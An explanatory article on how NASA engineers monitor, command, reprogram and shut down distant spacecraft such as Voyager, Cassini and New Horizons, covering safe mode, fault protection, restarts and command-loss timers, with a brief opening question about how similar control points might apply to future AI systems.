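# Keeping control of autonomous systems that need no resupply or human contact

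## Power, distance and the meaning of control

Voyager 1 is an uncrewed spacecraft that NASA launched in September 1977 to fly past Jupiter and Saturn. It had passed both by the end of 1980 and has been heading out of the solar system ever since. On 18 November 2026 it reached a distance of one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion kilometres, according to *NASA’s Voyager 1 Makes History Reaching One Light-Day from Earth* (2026) by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the mission. Nobody can refuel the craft or replace a part, but in early September 2026 it still carried out engineers' commands to switch three devices off and three others on.

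Most machines stay under human control partly because they need things from people. A lorry stops when nobody fills its tank, and an office computer stops when somebody unplugs it. Engineers lose this form of control over a deep-space craft at launch. After that, they can control it only through the radio link and what they built into it beforehand. Over half a century they have developed fairly definite methods for doing this, some of which have failed.

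A similar problem may arise with artificial intelligence. Today's AI systems need electricity, chips, money and repairs that people can withhold. If they come to need these less, how could people still stop or correct them, and how much of the spacecraft engineers' practice would apply?

### Why nobody steers Voyager by hand

Commands travel to a spacecraft on the uplink, and data come back on the downlink. The data include telemetry, which is measurements of the craft's own condition, such as voltages and the state of its computers. Both links are slow. *Voyager Interstellar Mission* (Matsumoto, 2016), written by a Voyager software engineer at JPL, puts the uplink at 16 bits per second and the normal downlink at 160. At that uplink rate, a line of a hundred characters takes 50 seconds to send, and sending it requires a 70-metre antenna.

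The delay is the bigger problem. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so at a distance of one light-day a command takes 24 hours to arrive, and a report of its effect takes another 24 to come back. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, said of saying hello to Voyager 1, "You go home and you wait two days" (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause*, 2026).

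Steering by hand means repeatedly observing a system and correcting it, which works only if the system changes slowly compared with the time each round takes. Signals between Earth and Voyager take about a day each way. This delay doesn't endanger Voyager's flight path, since there is nothing out there for it to hit, but it matters for the antenna, which small thrusters must keep pointed at Earth. If the dish began to drift, a correction from the ground would arrive two days after the drift started, and might not be received at all, because a dish that points elsewhere receives badly. A computer on board therefore does the pointing.

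In October 2026, for example, NASA used its large antennas to listen for Voyager 1 twice, 24 hours apart, on the 18th and 19th, and picked up nothing. The signal came back on the 20th, before the team had sent any command to deal with the problem. Engineers found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the craft's software had switched to the backups, but NASA JPL was still looking for the cause of the silence at the end of the month. Even if the team had sent a command within minutes of the first silence, it could not have seen any effect before the 20th.

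People therefore send Voyager mostly plans. Matsumoto describes a stored routine of measurements and calibrations that restarts automatically every year, and a table of antenna directions that reaches to 2030. The team adds extra activities, usually three months' worth at a time, but the mission continues without these additions. If no command arrives for six weeks, an onboard command-loss timer starts a recovery routine.

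### A power supply that nobody can refill

Sunlight is far too faint at these distances to power a spacecraft, so each Voyager carries three radioisotope generators. The plutonium-238 fuel in each generator decays at a fixed rate and gives off heat. Thermocouples, which are pairs of unlike semiconductors joined at one end, sit between the hot fuel and the cold outer shell. With the joined end hot and the other end cold, each pair produces a voltage that drives a current. The generator needs no moving parts, and no valve or switch controls the decay. RocketSTEM's *Radioisotope generators are the ‘nuclear batteries’ that power faraway spacecraft* puts the combined output of the three at launch at 470 watts, less than a hair dryer uses.

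How long that lasts is partly a matter of arithmetic. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of 87.7 years, meaning that half of any amount has decayed after that time. In 2016, 39 years after launch, decay alone would have left

$$470 \times 2^{-39/87.7} \approx 345 \text{ watts.}$$

Matsumoto reported an output of 252 watts for Voyager 1 that year. The thermocouples account for the roughly 93 watts lost for reasons other than decay. The impurities that make their semiconductor material conductive slowly settle out of it, and some of the material evaporates from the hot side. The thermocouples also convert a smaller share of the heat as the fuel cools, because their output depends on the temperature difference between their ends.

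The two losses are almost the same size. Decay had reduced the output to about 73 percent of its launch value, and the thermocouples had reduced what remained to about 73 percent again, a loss of roughly 0.8 percent a year for each. NASA JPL's *NASA Engineers Help Prolong Voyager 2’s Science Mission* (2026) puts the present loss at about 4 watts a year on each craft and attributes it to the dwindling plutonium. This is a simplification, because on the 2016 figures decay accounts for about 2 of the 4 watts.

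In 2016, Voyager 1 had about 52 watts more than the roughly 200 it needed to run with every science instrument off. Its power supply falls by 4 watts a year, so the surplus would have lasted 13 years. The team has made it last longer by switching off equipment. On 17 April 2026, engineers commanded Voyager 1 to shut down an instrument that had measured charged particles almost continuously since 1977. NASA JPL's *NASA Shuts Off Instrument on Voyager 1 to Keep Spacecraft Operating* (2026) reports that seven of the original ten instruments had been turned off, and that the scientists and engineers had agreed on the order of shutdown years before.

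Nearly every device still running on Voyager 2 also serves as a heater, so switching one off can lose heat as well as science. The thrusters run on hydrazine, and if the fuel lines froze, the craft could no longer keep its dish pointed at Earth. In 2016 the old tape recorder had to stay on because its warmth protected the lines. Ten years later, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Voyager 2 survives daring ‘big bang’ maneuver*, engineers turned off the tape recorder and two heaters and at the same moment turned on two other heaters and a propulsion device, saving nearly 10 watts. They had to make all the swaps at once because only the full set both saved power and put heat where the craft needed it. They also had no temperature readings from the coldest points of the fuel lines, because the designers in the 1970s had not expected the lines to freeze and put no sensors there.

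The team nicknamed the procedure the "Big Bang". It ran a power test and a thermal test on Voyager 2 in May and June 2026, made the swap on that spacecraft in July, and repeated the procedure on Voyager 1 in early September. Otherwise, NASA JPL would have had to turn off another of Voyager 1's instruments as early as summer 2027. At the present rate, a Voyager's power falls by ten watts in about two and a half years, which is consistent with the two extra years that mission manager Kareem Badaruddin hopes for.

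### Four abilities

Engineers' control of Voyager consists of four abilities: they can see its state, give it orders, change its program, and end its operation. The distinction matters because engineers can lose one of these abilities and keep another.

Operators monitor a distant system through telemetry, which can be missing or wrong. In 2022 Voyager 1 sent home invalid data about its orientation. NASA JPL's *Engineers Investigating NASA’s Voyager 1 Telemetry Data* reported that the radio signal had not weakened, which suggested that the dish was still facing Earth. The engineers could infer this only because they could measure the signal's strength without relying on the craft's computers.

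Orders can reach a spacecraft that is returning no readable data. In December 2023 Voyager 1 was "receiving and executing commands", according to NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer*, while a computer fault kept usable data from reaching Earth. Its data stopped again on 14 November 2026, four days before it was one light-day from Earth. In 1998 a faulty relay circuit on Voyager 2 issued an unintended command that switched off part of the transmitter. Matsumoto records a total loss of communication for two and a half days, until engineers, working without telemetry, switched the part back on by command.

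Changing a spacecraft's program can control what it will do on its own later, which an order alone may not. Voyager's fault protection, for example, is the onboard software and hardware that responds to failures without waiting for the ground. If the team commands a heater off for good to save power, a fault protection routine may turn it on again after a later fault. So the engineers send the command and also rewrite the routine, since the fault could occur when nobody on Earth is listening.

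NASA occasionally ends a spacecraft's operation deliberately. In the week that Foust (2026) surveyed the agency's ageing fleet in *Light-day journey*, it was shutting down Terra, an Earth-observing satellite launched in 1999 for a six-year mission. Deliberately ending Voyager's operation would also require commands. A silent transmitter would not be enough, because when the transmitter went silent in 1998, the receiver stayed on and the rest of the craft kept working.

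Engineers need the uplink to send orders, change a spacecraft's program or end its mission deliberately. Voyager 2 has had no backup receiver since 1978. If its remaining receiver failed, engineers would lose all three abilities, though they might still receive good telemetry. The craft would also keep operating, because both Voyagers carry a backup mission load, a set of stored instructions for continuing a reduced mission if commands can no longer reach them.

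### Control points

With a machine on Earth there is usually another way. Someone who cannot give it orders can still cut off something it needs. A control point is something a system needs, or must pass through, that a person can withhold or close in order to stop or steer it. Plenty of things look like control points and are not, or are weak ones, and four questions sort them out:

1. Can someone withhold it? There has to be an identifiable person or body with the means to do so.
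2. Can they do it quickly? A fuel delivery that comes once a year gives a hold over next year, which is no help if the harm takes an afternoon.
3. Can they do it for this system alone? Cutting the electricity to a whole district would stop one machine in it, and also the hospital. People hesitate to use a switch like that, with good reason.
4. Does the system lack a substitute? A mains plug is a poor control point for a machine with a large battery, or for one that can draw on another socket.

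Before any of these questions arise, the definition requires that the system really need the thing being withheld. Money does not meet this condition for the Voyager spacecraft, although the mission on Earth depends on it. Voyager costs NASA about $5–7 million a year, by Foust's figures, and NASA could withhold that from Voyager alone without much delay. The control room would close and the antennas would turn to other work, but the spacecraft would continue its yearly routine.

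The uplink is similar. The only antenna able to reach Voyager 2 was down for repair in late 2025 and early 2026, but engineers could still test the craft in May. An open uplink is valuable for control because engineers can use it to steer the craft or switch parts of it off, but they cannot do either by cutting contact.

Whether people can stop a system by cutting off its power depends on the source. They can withhold mains electricity or fuel delivered by lorry. They cannot practically withhold sunlight from a satellite's solar panels, and the sunlight will not run out on any timescale that matters, although the panels and batteries will wear. Voyager's plutonium is also out of reach, but it runs down by itself. This will end the mission if nothing else does first, but nobody can use it to stop the craft.

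Voyager suggests that a power supply that runs down is a weak safeguard, even though the machine must eventually stop. Nobody can choose the date, and it is hard to predict. In 2016 Matsumoto was planning for a mission that would last until 2025 and possibly beyond. In November 2026 Joe Westlake, who heads the NASA division responsible for the Voyagers, told Foust that power was "probably one of our last concerns". Westlake was more worried about a diaphragm that is breaking up inside a fuel tank and could disable the thrusters. The engineers also moved the date by perhaps two years, with no new fuel, by working out which six devices to switch.

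## Safe mode: how a spacecraft protects itself and waits for orders

Some faults can destroy a spacecraft before anyone on Earth hears of them. NASA's Cassini, which reached Saturn in 2004, had a valve that let high-pressure gas into its fuel tanks. A signal from Saturn takes more than an hour to reach Earth, so if the valve had failed to close, the pressure could have reached a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, uses this example to explain why engineers put fault protection on the spacecraft.

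Onboard fault protection rarely resolves a problem by itself. It usually puts the spacecraft into safe mode, a stable, low-power state in which the craft stops its normal work, keeps its essential systems running and waits for orders. This gives engineers time to find out what went wrong, provided that the craft is stable and the orders arrive before a resource it needs runs out.

### From a measurement to a response

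A monitor is a routine that repeatedly compares a measurement, such as a voltage, with a preset threshold. One bad reading may be noise, so the monitor counts consecutive bad readings and acts only when the count passes a limit. Engineers also use this count, called a persistence filter, to give newly switched-on equipment time to settle or to let another monitor react first.

Once the fault has lasted long enough, the monitor requests a response, which is a stored set of commands. The response disables itself after its final action so that a false alarm cannot keep triggering it. The one exception is the command-loss response, which repeats until an order arrives.

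Engineers want to be able to adjust the length of fault filters from the ground as they learn how the craft behaves, because a short filter trips on noise and a long one may trip too late. Some responses are drastic, such as an irreversible hardware swap. If a bad sensor could trigger one by mistake, JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) calls for two independent detections at the same time.

Suppose that one of Cassini's three radioisotope generators develops a short circuit. The voltage drops throughout the craft, and if it drops far enough the main computer loses power. Safe mode is a program on that computer, so something else has to act first. Morgan describes the sequence there and, more fully, in a later book chapter (Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*):

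1. The power subsystem, which has fault protection of its own, measures a voltage below the threshold for the full length of the persistence filter.
2. It isolates all three generators with diodes, which pass current in one direction only, so that the shorted generator cannot drain the others.
3. It switches off everything the craft can do without. The voltage recovers, and the subsystem turns the essential equipment back on, including the main computer.
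4. It sets three flags, one for each generator, as a record that the voltage failed.
5. The main computer starts up, reads the flags and checks the generators. It reconnects those that work and clears their flags.
6. It runs the safe-mode response. This turns off the instruments, lowers the data rates in both directions and switches to a low-gain antenna, which has a broad beam and needs no exact pointing.

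Nobody on Earth takes part in any of this. Over an hour later, engineers would receive a signal carrying five bits per second.

By the end of 2010, Cassini had gone into safe mode six times. Morgan attributes two cases to operators' mistakes in stored commands, two to cosmic rays, one to an over-sensitive setting, and one to a backup star-tracking camera that was misaligned with its twin. None came from a shorted generator. JPL's design rules do not require protection against operators' mistakes, but safe mode worked in those cases too because it does not depend on the cause of the trouble.

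To keep the design manageable, engineers assume that faults are not deliberate and that they come one at a time. They therefore treat anything else a monitor detects during a response as a symptom of the first fault.

### What makes a state safe

If a fault threatens a JPL spacecraft, the craft must put itself into a "safe, sustainable, ground commandable mode" that preserves vital resources and sends at least a plain radio signal to Earth. *Initialization*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, reprints this JPL requirement and the reasons for it.

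A safe craft has a stable temperature and orientation, and it takes in more power than it uses. To be sustainable, this state has to last as long as the planned gaps between contacts, typically 14 days, partly because missions share antennas. A team that misses one session with its craft should be able to wait for the next one without declaring an emergency and making other missions reschedule.

The vital resources include power, heat and consumables such as fuel. A craft that spent two weeks firing its thrusters to stay steady might survive the fault but still have too little fuel left for its mission.

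The craft must also be commandable, meaning able to receive, accept and carry out an order. According to NASA's page, restoring a lost function is not enough if the resulting state still threatens the mission. The page lists "unresponsiveness to operator control" among such threats, along with stress and loss of consumables. A craft that cannot take orders therefore fails the requirement, even if everything else on it works.

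The signal to Earth can be a bare carrier, a radio wave with no data on it. It can be intermittent, but its timing must be predictable so that engineers know when to listen and can treat silence at that time as evidence of a further problem.

These conditions can conflict, for instance when the orientation that protects the hardware points the antenna away from Earth. JPL puts hardware safety first, the uplink second and the downlink third, but says the craft must have an uplink in the long term whatever happens. Engineers can still help a craft that receives signals but cannot send them, as they did with Voyager 2 in 1998.

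Two weeks in safe mode is sometimes too long. At Saturn, Cassini needed three small course corrections on every orbit, and a long stay in safe mode could have carried it off its planned route. Engineers therefore added a second response in 2003. One hour after safe mode began, it raised the downlink rate from 5 to 1,896 bits per second and the uplink rate from about 8 to 250. This cut the time needed to send 100,000 bits of diagnostic data from more than five and a half hours to less than a minute.

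### Restarts that keep less each time

Spacecraft computers often recover from software errors by restarting. This helps only if the restart clears whatever caused the error. The computer normally keeps some information through a restart, such as the spacecraft's orientation, the time, which devices work and where files are stored. Any of this information may be wrong.

NASA's rules call for restarting a spacecraft's computer in stages. Each time an attempt fails, the next relies on less of the stored state, until the computer starts from a configuration that engineers fully know and have tested. After repeated failures, all stored state must be "presumed suspect and expendable". The computer must still keep track of failed attempts, or it would begin again at the first stage every time. It also records how far each attempt got and transmits the record to Earth.

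The last stage is the minimal boot, which starts only what the craft needs to stay safe and receive commands. Some missions have carried a separate version of the flight software for this stage that can run without the file system, so a damaged file system cannot block every restart at the same point.

NASA lost its comet probe Deep Impact in August 2013, apparently because its fault-protection software kept restarting the computer without fixing the cause. According to Mike A'Hearn, the mission's chief scientist, the software would have misread any date after 11 August 2013 and restarted the computer (Vergano, 2013, *NASA Declares End to Deep Impact Comet Mission*). Restarting did not change the date, so the restarts would have continued endlessly.

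A'Hearn told Spaceflight Now that the onboard time had overflowed, meaning that the number had grown too large for the space reserved for it. The date would fit a 32-bit counter of tenths of a second that began at the start of 2000. Such a counter overflows after

$$\frac{2^{32}}{10} \text{ seconds} \approx 4{,}971 \text{ days,}$$

which is on 11 August 2013. Officially the matter is less settled. JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Comet Hunter Mission Comes to an End* (2013) mentions a potential problem with the computer's time tagging but describes the exact cause as unknown.

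A computer that keeps restarting cannot hold the craft steady. JPL's *Team Attempts to Restore Communications* (2013) explains that the thrusters would have stopped correcting the craft's orientation, so nobody could know where the antennas pointed, and that the fixed solar array might have faced away from the Sun.

The team was also slow to discover the loss. According to Lakdawalla's *Deep Impact in trouble* (2013), it contacted Deep Impact only about once a week and could date the loss only to between 11 and 14 August. It worked out the cause on 30 August. NASA's *Deep Impact Flyby S/C Declared Lost* records that the team then tried low-level commands to the hardware and concluded on 16 September that it had no plausible way left to recover the craft.

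NASA lists the time among the stored state that later restarts should stop relying on. If A'Hearn's account is right, a restart that set the clock to an earlier date might have broken the cycle.

### Why people restart the work

JPL programs a spacecraft to respond to a fault on its own only if ground controllers cannot practically respond, or if the fault needs action within two weeks. People still diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal operation. If a fault response has stopped a routine sequence of commands, the spacecraft should not resume that sequence on its own.

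A monitor can detect that a voltage is low but not why. To find the reason, engineers may have to compare hundreds of telemetry items with old records and design documents. The fault may also lie in the commands, as it did in two of Cassini's six cases. In that case, a craft that resumed where it had stopped would run into the same mistake again.

In ordinary flight, a false alarm must not endanger the craft. The craft can then reasonably stop work on fairly weak evidence of a fault, since an unnecessary stop loses some working time and little else.

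During a few events, though, stopping is more dangerous than continuing. To enter orbit around a planet, a craft has to slow down by firing its engine at the right moment. If it went into safe mode halfway through, it could fly past the planet with no second chance. For critical events like this, JPL ranks completing the event above the safety of the craft, which reverses the usual order. Fault protection still runs, but the craft then resumes the critical commands without waiting for instructions from Earth.

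Engineers can also disable some monitors beforehand so that a false alarm does not interrupt the event. A craft with only one computer may have to restart it during the event, so the design must allow for that. If a craft has several computers, it may ignore one that fails and rely on the rest.

On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons became the first probe to visit Pluto, its main computer was compressing stored pictures while writing the flyby commands into memory. Lakdawalla (2015) reports in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* that the two tasks together overloaded the processor. The craft switched to its backup computer, went into safe mode and stopped its observations. NASA found a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the command sequence, but no fault in the hardware or software.

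Nautilus' *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, an extract from a book by the mission's leader, Alan Stern, and the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, describes how the control room lost the spacecraft's signal. Brian Bauer, who had programmed the recovery procedure, suggested that the computer had overloaded and that, if so, a signal from the backup would arrive in 60 to 90 minutes. It arrived after 90. The case shows why JPL wants a predictable signal, since the team could test Bauer's diagnosis by checking whether the signal arrived when he had predicted.

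The team had three days before the flyby sequence was due to start. Sending a command and receiving confirmation took nine hours, which would have allowed eight exchanges, but writing and testing the commands left time for only three. In the first, the team restored the normal data rate, about 100 times faster than the emergency rate. In the second, it switched the spacecraft back to its main computer, which nobody had ever done in flight. In the third, it resent the flyby commands, along with dozens of supporting files that the spacecraft had lost in the restart. The team finished four hours before the deadline. It gave up 30 of 496 planned observations, none of them essential to the mission's main goals.

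A three-day recovery, like the one on the way to Pluto, would have been too slow to be useful during the flyby. Engineers had prepared an "encounter mode" for that period. If the computer failed, it would restart and rejoin the timetable in about seven minutes, without entering safe mode. The craft would also make each of its most important observations twice, at least seven minutes apart, so that a single restart could not spoil both.

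### When the safeguard is the fault

NASA launched Lewis, a small satellite, on 23 August 1997 and lost it within days. Its safe mode was supposed to keep its solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without help. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) attributes the loss to a technically flawed safe mode and a ground crew that relied on it without monitoring the satellite closely enough.

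The flaw was in how the satellite controlled its orientation. Any rigid object has three natural axes of rotation, and a spin about the middle one is unstable, which is why a book tossed in the air spinning about that axis starts to tumble. In safe mode, Lewis pointed its middle axis at the Sun and used its thrusters to keep it there. Its single gyroscope measured rotation only about the other two axes, so the control system could not detect a spin building up about the middle one.

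On 25 August operators found the Lewis satellite turned partly away from the Sun with its battery 43 percent discharged. They put it into safe mode and watched it stay stable for four hours. Because there was only one crew, they then left for about nine hours' rest. While they were away, the thrusters fired too much in controlling the satellite's orientation. The onboard processor detected this, disabled them and switched to the second set, which it also disabled for firing too much. Lewis then drifted into a spin with its panels edge-on to the Sun.

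Cutting off thrusters that fire too much is a sensible precaution, but here it removed Lewis's only way of facing the Sun. By the time the crew noticed, the battery was 72 percent discharged. Contacts lasted about five minutes each. During the final contact, the hurried crew sent three commands to slow the spin but addressed two of them wrongly.

On 27 February 2025, the day after launch, NASA lost contact with Lunar Trailblazer, a probe meant to map water on the Moon. The loss involved almost every step from measurement to response. The sequence that safe mode used to aim the solar arrays contained a sign error. According to NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026), the software pointed the arrays 180 degrees away from the Sun.

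NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) lists what else went wrong. Someone had set the threshold for excess voltage too low, so a monitor tripped falsely four times. A specialist had worked out the right value before launch, but it was never put into the software. One fault response should have stopped the safe-mode sequence but didn't, so the two sent conflicting commands to the solar arrays, and the computer restarted. The restarts eventually reached a preset limit.

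The review board thought the team could have recovered from any one of these faults, given enough time. But the protection is designed for one fault at a time, and here safe mode itself contained one of the faults, so a false alarm could endanger a healthy craft. The team had never fully tested the array pointing with the final flight software. The board thought such a test should have caught the sign error.

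Spare copies, another common protection, can fail together. Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter carried several identical copies of its file system. After launch, engineers discovered that a single solar flare could corrupt them all (NASA, *Anomalous Flight Conditions May Trigger Common-Mode Failures in Highly Redundant Systems*, 2007). The danger was greatest during aerobraking, when the orbiter slowed down by dipping into the Martian atmosphere. Corruption could have ended the mission if the computer had needed those files to restart or enter safe mode, according to NASA's handbook.

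The arithmetic is simple. Let $p$ be the chance that an independent accident spoils one copy, and $c$ the chance of a flare that spoils every copy. With two copies, the chance of losing both is roughly

$$p^2 + c.$$

If, for illustration, $p$ is one in a thousand and $c$ is one in ten thousand, the first term is one in a million and $c$ is a hundred times larger. A third copy does not reduce $c$. A minimal boot that needs no files helps more, because it does not depend on files the flare could damage.

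### Waiting when contact is rare

Voyager's command computer has an error routine for certain hardware and software faults. Originally, the routine put the craft into a quiet state and waited for instructions from the ground. Matsumoto considers this ideal for the years of the planetary flybys, when the team sent new command sequences every month, and every few days near a planet.

Later, help could take much longer. By 2016 about 12 people were running both Voyager spacecraft and had to compete for antenna time. Faults also tended to happen when nobody was listening. In 2010 a single bit flipped in the computer that formats Voyager 2's data, and the team took about two weeks to start receiving engineering data again. A craft built to the typical 14-day standard would have used up its guaranteed time before engineers could see properly what was wrong.

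In 1995, Voyager engineers changed the error routine with a patch that automatically restarts some critical functions after an error. They linked it into the working software on Voyager 2 in 2005 and on Voyager 1 in 2006. When one of Voyager 1's command processors went into the error routine in 2014, the patch worked as designed.

Both versions of the routine fit JPL's principle that a craft should handle by itself only what the ground cannot handle in time. When contact was frequent, the craft could wait for people to decide with little risk. As contact became rare, waiting meant leaving critical functions off for days or weeks, with no guarantee that the craft could still take orders afterward. The patch also carries a risk, because the craft restarts those functions before anyone has found the cause of the error, and the error may return.

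The Voyager team still had the spacecraft wait for people in some cases. After certain faults, a timer turns the craft towards the Sun, and the team lengthened it from 2 days to 30 to give people longer to respond. The team also added a last resort to the routine that handles a loss of power, in which the craft transmits a carrier signal with no data, uses as little power as it can, and waits for commands from the ground.

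## Command-loss timers: what happens when no orders arrive

A spacecraft in safe mode waits for orders, but it can't receive them if its receiver has broken. Receiver faults are also harder than most to detect on board. Voyager's computer can check its transmitters by measuring their output power. *Voyager Telecommunications* (Ludwig and Taylor, 2002) describes a routine that takes this measurement at four points and switches to a spare unit if a reading drops too low. A similar check on the receiver would reveal little, because the spacecraft hears nothing whether its receiver has broken or Earth has sent no signal that week.

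A command-loss timer counts down continuously, and every command the craft receives resets it to its starting value, usually several days according to Morgan. If it reaches zero, the software proceeds as if something on board has broken and starts a recovery routine. The timer is in effect a very long persistence filter in which the bad reading is the absence of commands.

Ludwig and Taylor mention in a footnote that a mistake in the control room or a problem at the ground antenna can also make the timer run out. Operators therefore send a command whose only purpose is to reset it. The Voyager team tries to do this every week, but Matsumoto calls it a best-effort approach, usually with no antenna booked to confirm that the command arrived.

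### Trying every combination

When Cassini's timer reached zero, its response was to try one radio configuration after another:

1. It ran the safe-mode response, turned the main dish towards the Sun and put the radio into a known state. Seen from Saturn, Earth is never more than about six degrees from the Sun, so this also pointed the craft roughly at Earth. Then it waited 15 hours.
2. It swapped a first group of radio units for their spares and waited five to seven hours.
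3. It made further swaps, including a change of antenna, with a similar pause after each group.
4. It switched to its second main computer and started again.

The pauses gave people time to try each configuration. A command took over an hour to reach Saturn and the reply took as long again, so a five-hour pause allowed at most two complete exchanges. As soon as a command got through, the response halted, the timer reset and the craft stayed in the configuration that had worked, so people could restore contact without knowing which unit had failed.

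Unlike JPL's other fault responses, the command-loss response could run indefinitely. This is likely because engineers normally take over when a response ends, but if the command-loss response gave up, nobody could. The craft would then stay out of reach even if a later attempt would have worked. A false alarm also seems to do little harm, since any command that arrives will end the loop.

Switching to spare hardware restores contact only if the spares work. On 6 April 1978, the year before Voyager 2 reached Jupiter, its fault protection switched it from its main receiver to the backup, in which a capacitor had already failed. Engineers managed to command the craft back to the main receiver, but that then failed too, and no command could reach it. Seven days later the fault protection switched to the damaged backup again, and Voyager 2 has depended on it ever since.

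An automatic swap moved Voyager 2 from a working receiver to a damaged one, and the engineers could only wait until a second swap, about a week later, saved the mission. If the routine had disabled itself after one run, as an ordinary response would, the spacecraft would have flown past four planets with no way to receive commands.

Without a working capacitor, the damaged receiver can no longer follow a signal whose frequency drifts. A healthy Voyager receiver can work with signals across about 100,000 hertz, but this one needs a signal within 100 hertz of the frequency its circuit is tuned to. That frequency moves by about 100 hertz for every quarter of a degree that the receiver warms or cools. Earth's rotation also carries the transmitting antenna towards or away from the craft, which shifts the incoming signal by far more than 100 hertz.

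The ground station therefore continuously adjusts its transmission to cancel the effect of the motion. When Ludwig and Taylor wrote, engineers also swept a test signal across the likely frequencies about twice a week and checked the telemetry to see which one the craft received best. After any change that affected the craft's temperature, they sent no commands for up to three days.

### Four tries, then the backup mission load

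Unlike Cassini's, Voyager's present routine eventually stops running. According to *Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition*, a planning document last updated in 1997, the software permanently disables it after four runs. The computer also interleaves the recovery commands with the regular sequence instead of stopping the craft's work first, so the instruments keep measuring while the radio hardware changes.

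With the timer at six weeks, the plan ran as follows:

| Time since the last command | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | The timer expires and the recovery routine runs for the first time |
| 8 weeks | The first stage of the backup mission load begins |
| About 26½ weeks | The fourth and last run begins |
| 29 weeks, 4 days, 3 hours | The second stage of the load begins |

The second stage comes 23 weeks, 4 days and 3 hours after the first run starts. This odd figure is easier to understand next to the one for the four-week timer that Voyager used until the winter of 1995–96, which was 17 weeks, 4 days and 3 hours. Lengthening the timer by two weeks delayed the second stage by six, so the timer must run out three more times between the first run and the fourth. The plan puts the second stage about three weeks after the fourth run begins. That leaves 18 days and 3 hours for the first three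 runs, or about six days each:

$$3 \times (\text{6 weeks} + \text{6 days 1 hour}) + \text{3 weeks} = \text{23 weeks 4 days 3 hours.}$$

The craft would thus spend about five and a half months trying to restore contact before it settled into the final arrangement.

The first stage could start later than the table shows. In the 1990s the team sent extra activities in six-month batches, and the load would not start until a day after the current batch had finished. Engineers therefore did not have to check every new batch for conflicts with a program that would probably never run.

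The load continues the work that needs no help from Earth. Voyager would continue to measure magnetic fields, particles and plasma waves, send the results home at the normal rate, and calibrate its instruments once a month. The stored table of antenna directions would keep the dish pointed at Earth.

The load leaves out two kinds of calibration manoeuvre: rolls to calibrate the craft's magnetometer, and checks of the dish's aim against the Sun sensor. Both may require corrected settings from the ground, which could not arrive while the load was running.

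The second stage makes changes that engineers would otherwise have made as needed. It shuts down the movable platform that carried the cameras and sets the transmitter to high power. It also makes the course-correction thrusters available as a second backup for aiming the dish, in case both normal sets have failed.

In the 1997 plan, the routine for handling computer errors made the craft wait for orders from the ground during normal operations, but under the backup load it would restart the sequence by itself, because nobody could send the order to resume.

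A program for a craft that may run unattended for years also has to allow for the craft's decline. The 1997 version, the seventh that engineers had loaded on Voyager 2, included dates to stop using the gyroscopes and the tape recorder. In 2016 Matsumoto was planning a schedule for switching off the instruments too, generally with each instrument's heater switched off first. While commands still get through, the team can revise these dates as it sees how fast the power is falling.

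Voyager 2 first received a backup load after the receiver failures of 1978, and Voyager 1 got one later. Neither craft had activated its load by 2016, and NASA doesn't appear to have reported an activation since.

### How long to wait

If a command-loss timer is too short, a few missed resets will make the craft start swapping hardware that works, but if it is too long, a craft whose receiver has failed will do nothing about it for weeks.

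Switching equipment unnecessarily is risky, as the defective spare showed in 1978. Voyager 2 also has a faulty relay circuit, which cut off its transmitter in 1998 and issued unintended commands again in 2006 and 2011. The command-loss routine works by switching equipment, so it gives the circuit more chances to misfire. Engineers have rewritten the routine to reduce this danger.

Suppose, for illustration, that each weekly reset has a chance $p$ of one in ten of failing, and that the failures are independent. A timer of $n$ weeks expires falsely only if $n$ resets in a row fail, which has the probability

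$$p^n.$$

For a two-week timer this is one in a hundred. For a six-week timer it is one in a million. The difference is easier to picture as the average wait until the first false expiry, which is

$$\frac{p^{-n} - 1}{1 - p} \text{ weeks.}$$

This comes to 110 weeks, or a little over two years, for the two-week timer and about 1.1 million weeks, or roughly 21,000 years, for the six-week timer. Given that difference, waiting four more weeks seems a minor drawback for a craft that has nothing to run into.

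But the same formula gives over two hundred years for Voyager's earlier four-week timer. If missed resets were independent, the engineers would have gained nothing useful by moving from four weeks to six. They were probably thinking of other kinds of failure, in which several resets fail together.

All the resets depend on the same small team and much of the same equipment. For Voyager 2 they also depend on a single antenna, the 70-metre dish at Canberra in Australia, because no other dish that size can see that part of the southern sky. If the dish is out of action for six weeks, all six resets fail for one reason. The arithmetic is the same as for the copies of Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's file system. If $c$ is the chance that one cause blocks every reset in a six-week window, the chance of a false expiry is roughly

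$$p^6 + c.$$

Suppose the dish breaks down for six weeks once in twenty years. Twenty years contain about 174 six-week windows, so $c$ is about 0.006, nearly 6,000 times the one-in-a-million probability from independent failures. Sending resets twice a week would make the independent-failure term far smaller but would not change $c$. To keep the timer from expiring during such an outage, it must be set for longer than the outage, or the commands need another route.

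Real outages have been much longer than six weeks. The Canberra dish went out of service in March 2020 for repairs expected to take 11 months, according to JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Antenna Upgrades to Affect Voyager Communications*. On 29 October, the team sent Voyager 2 its first commands since mid-March (JPL, *NASA Contacts Voyager 2 Using Upgraded Deep Space Network Dish*, 2020).

That is a gap of more than 32 weeks. With a six-week timer and the 1997 schedule, the recovery routine would have started around the end of April, and the second stage of the backup load in early October. The timer is adjustable and the team knew when the dish would close, so they presumably lengthened the timer beforehand.

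Arkansas Online's *After long split Earth and Voyager 2 talking again* reports that the October test reset the timer, and compares the device to a dead man's switch, the control that stops a train if the driver lets go. The comparison fits the countdown better than what happens when it runs out, because the 1997 plan was for Voyager to keep working.

The dish closed again from 4 May 2025 until February 2026, reopening briefly in August and December. By then it was the only antenna in NASA's network powerful enough to command either Voyager, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Engineers Revive Long-Dormant Thrusters on Voyager 1* (2025), so the repairs interrupted commands to both craft.

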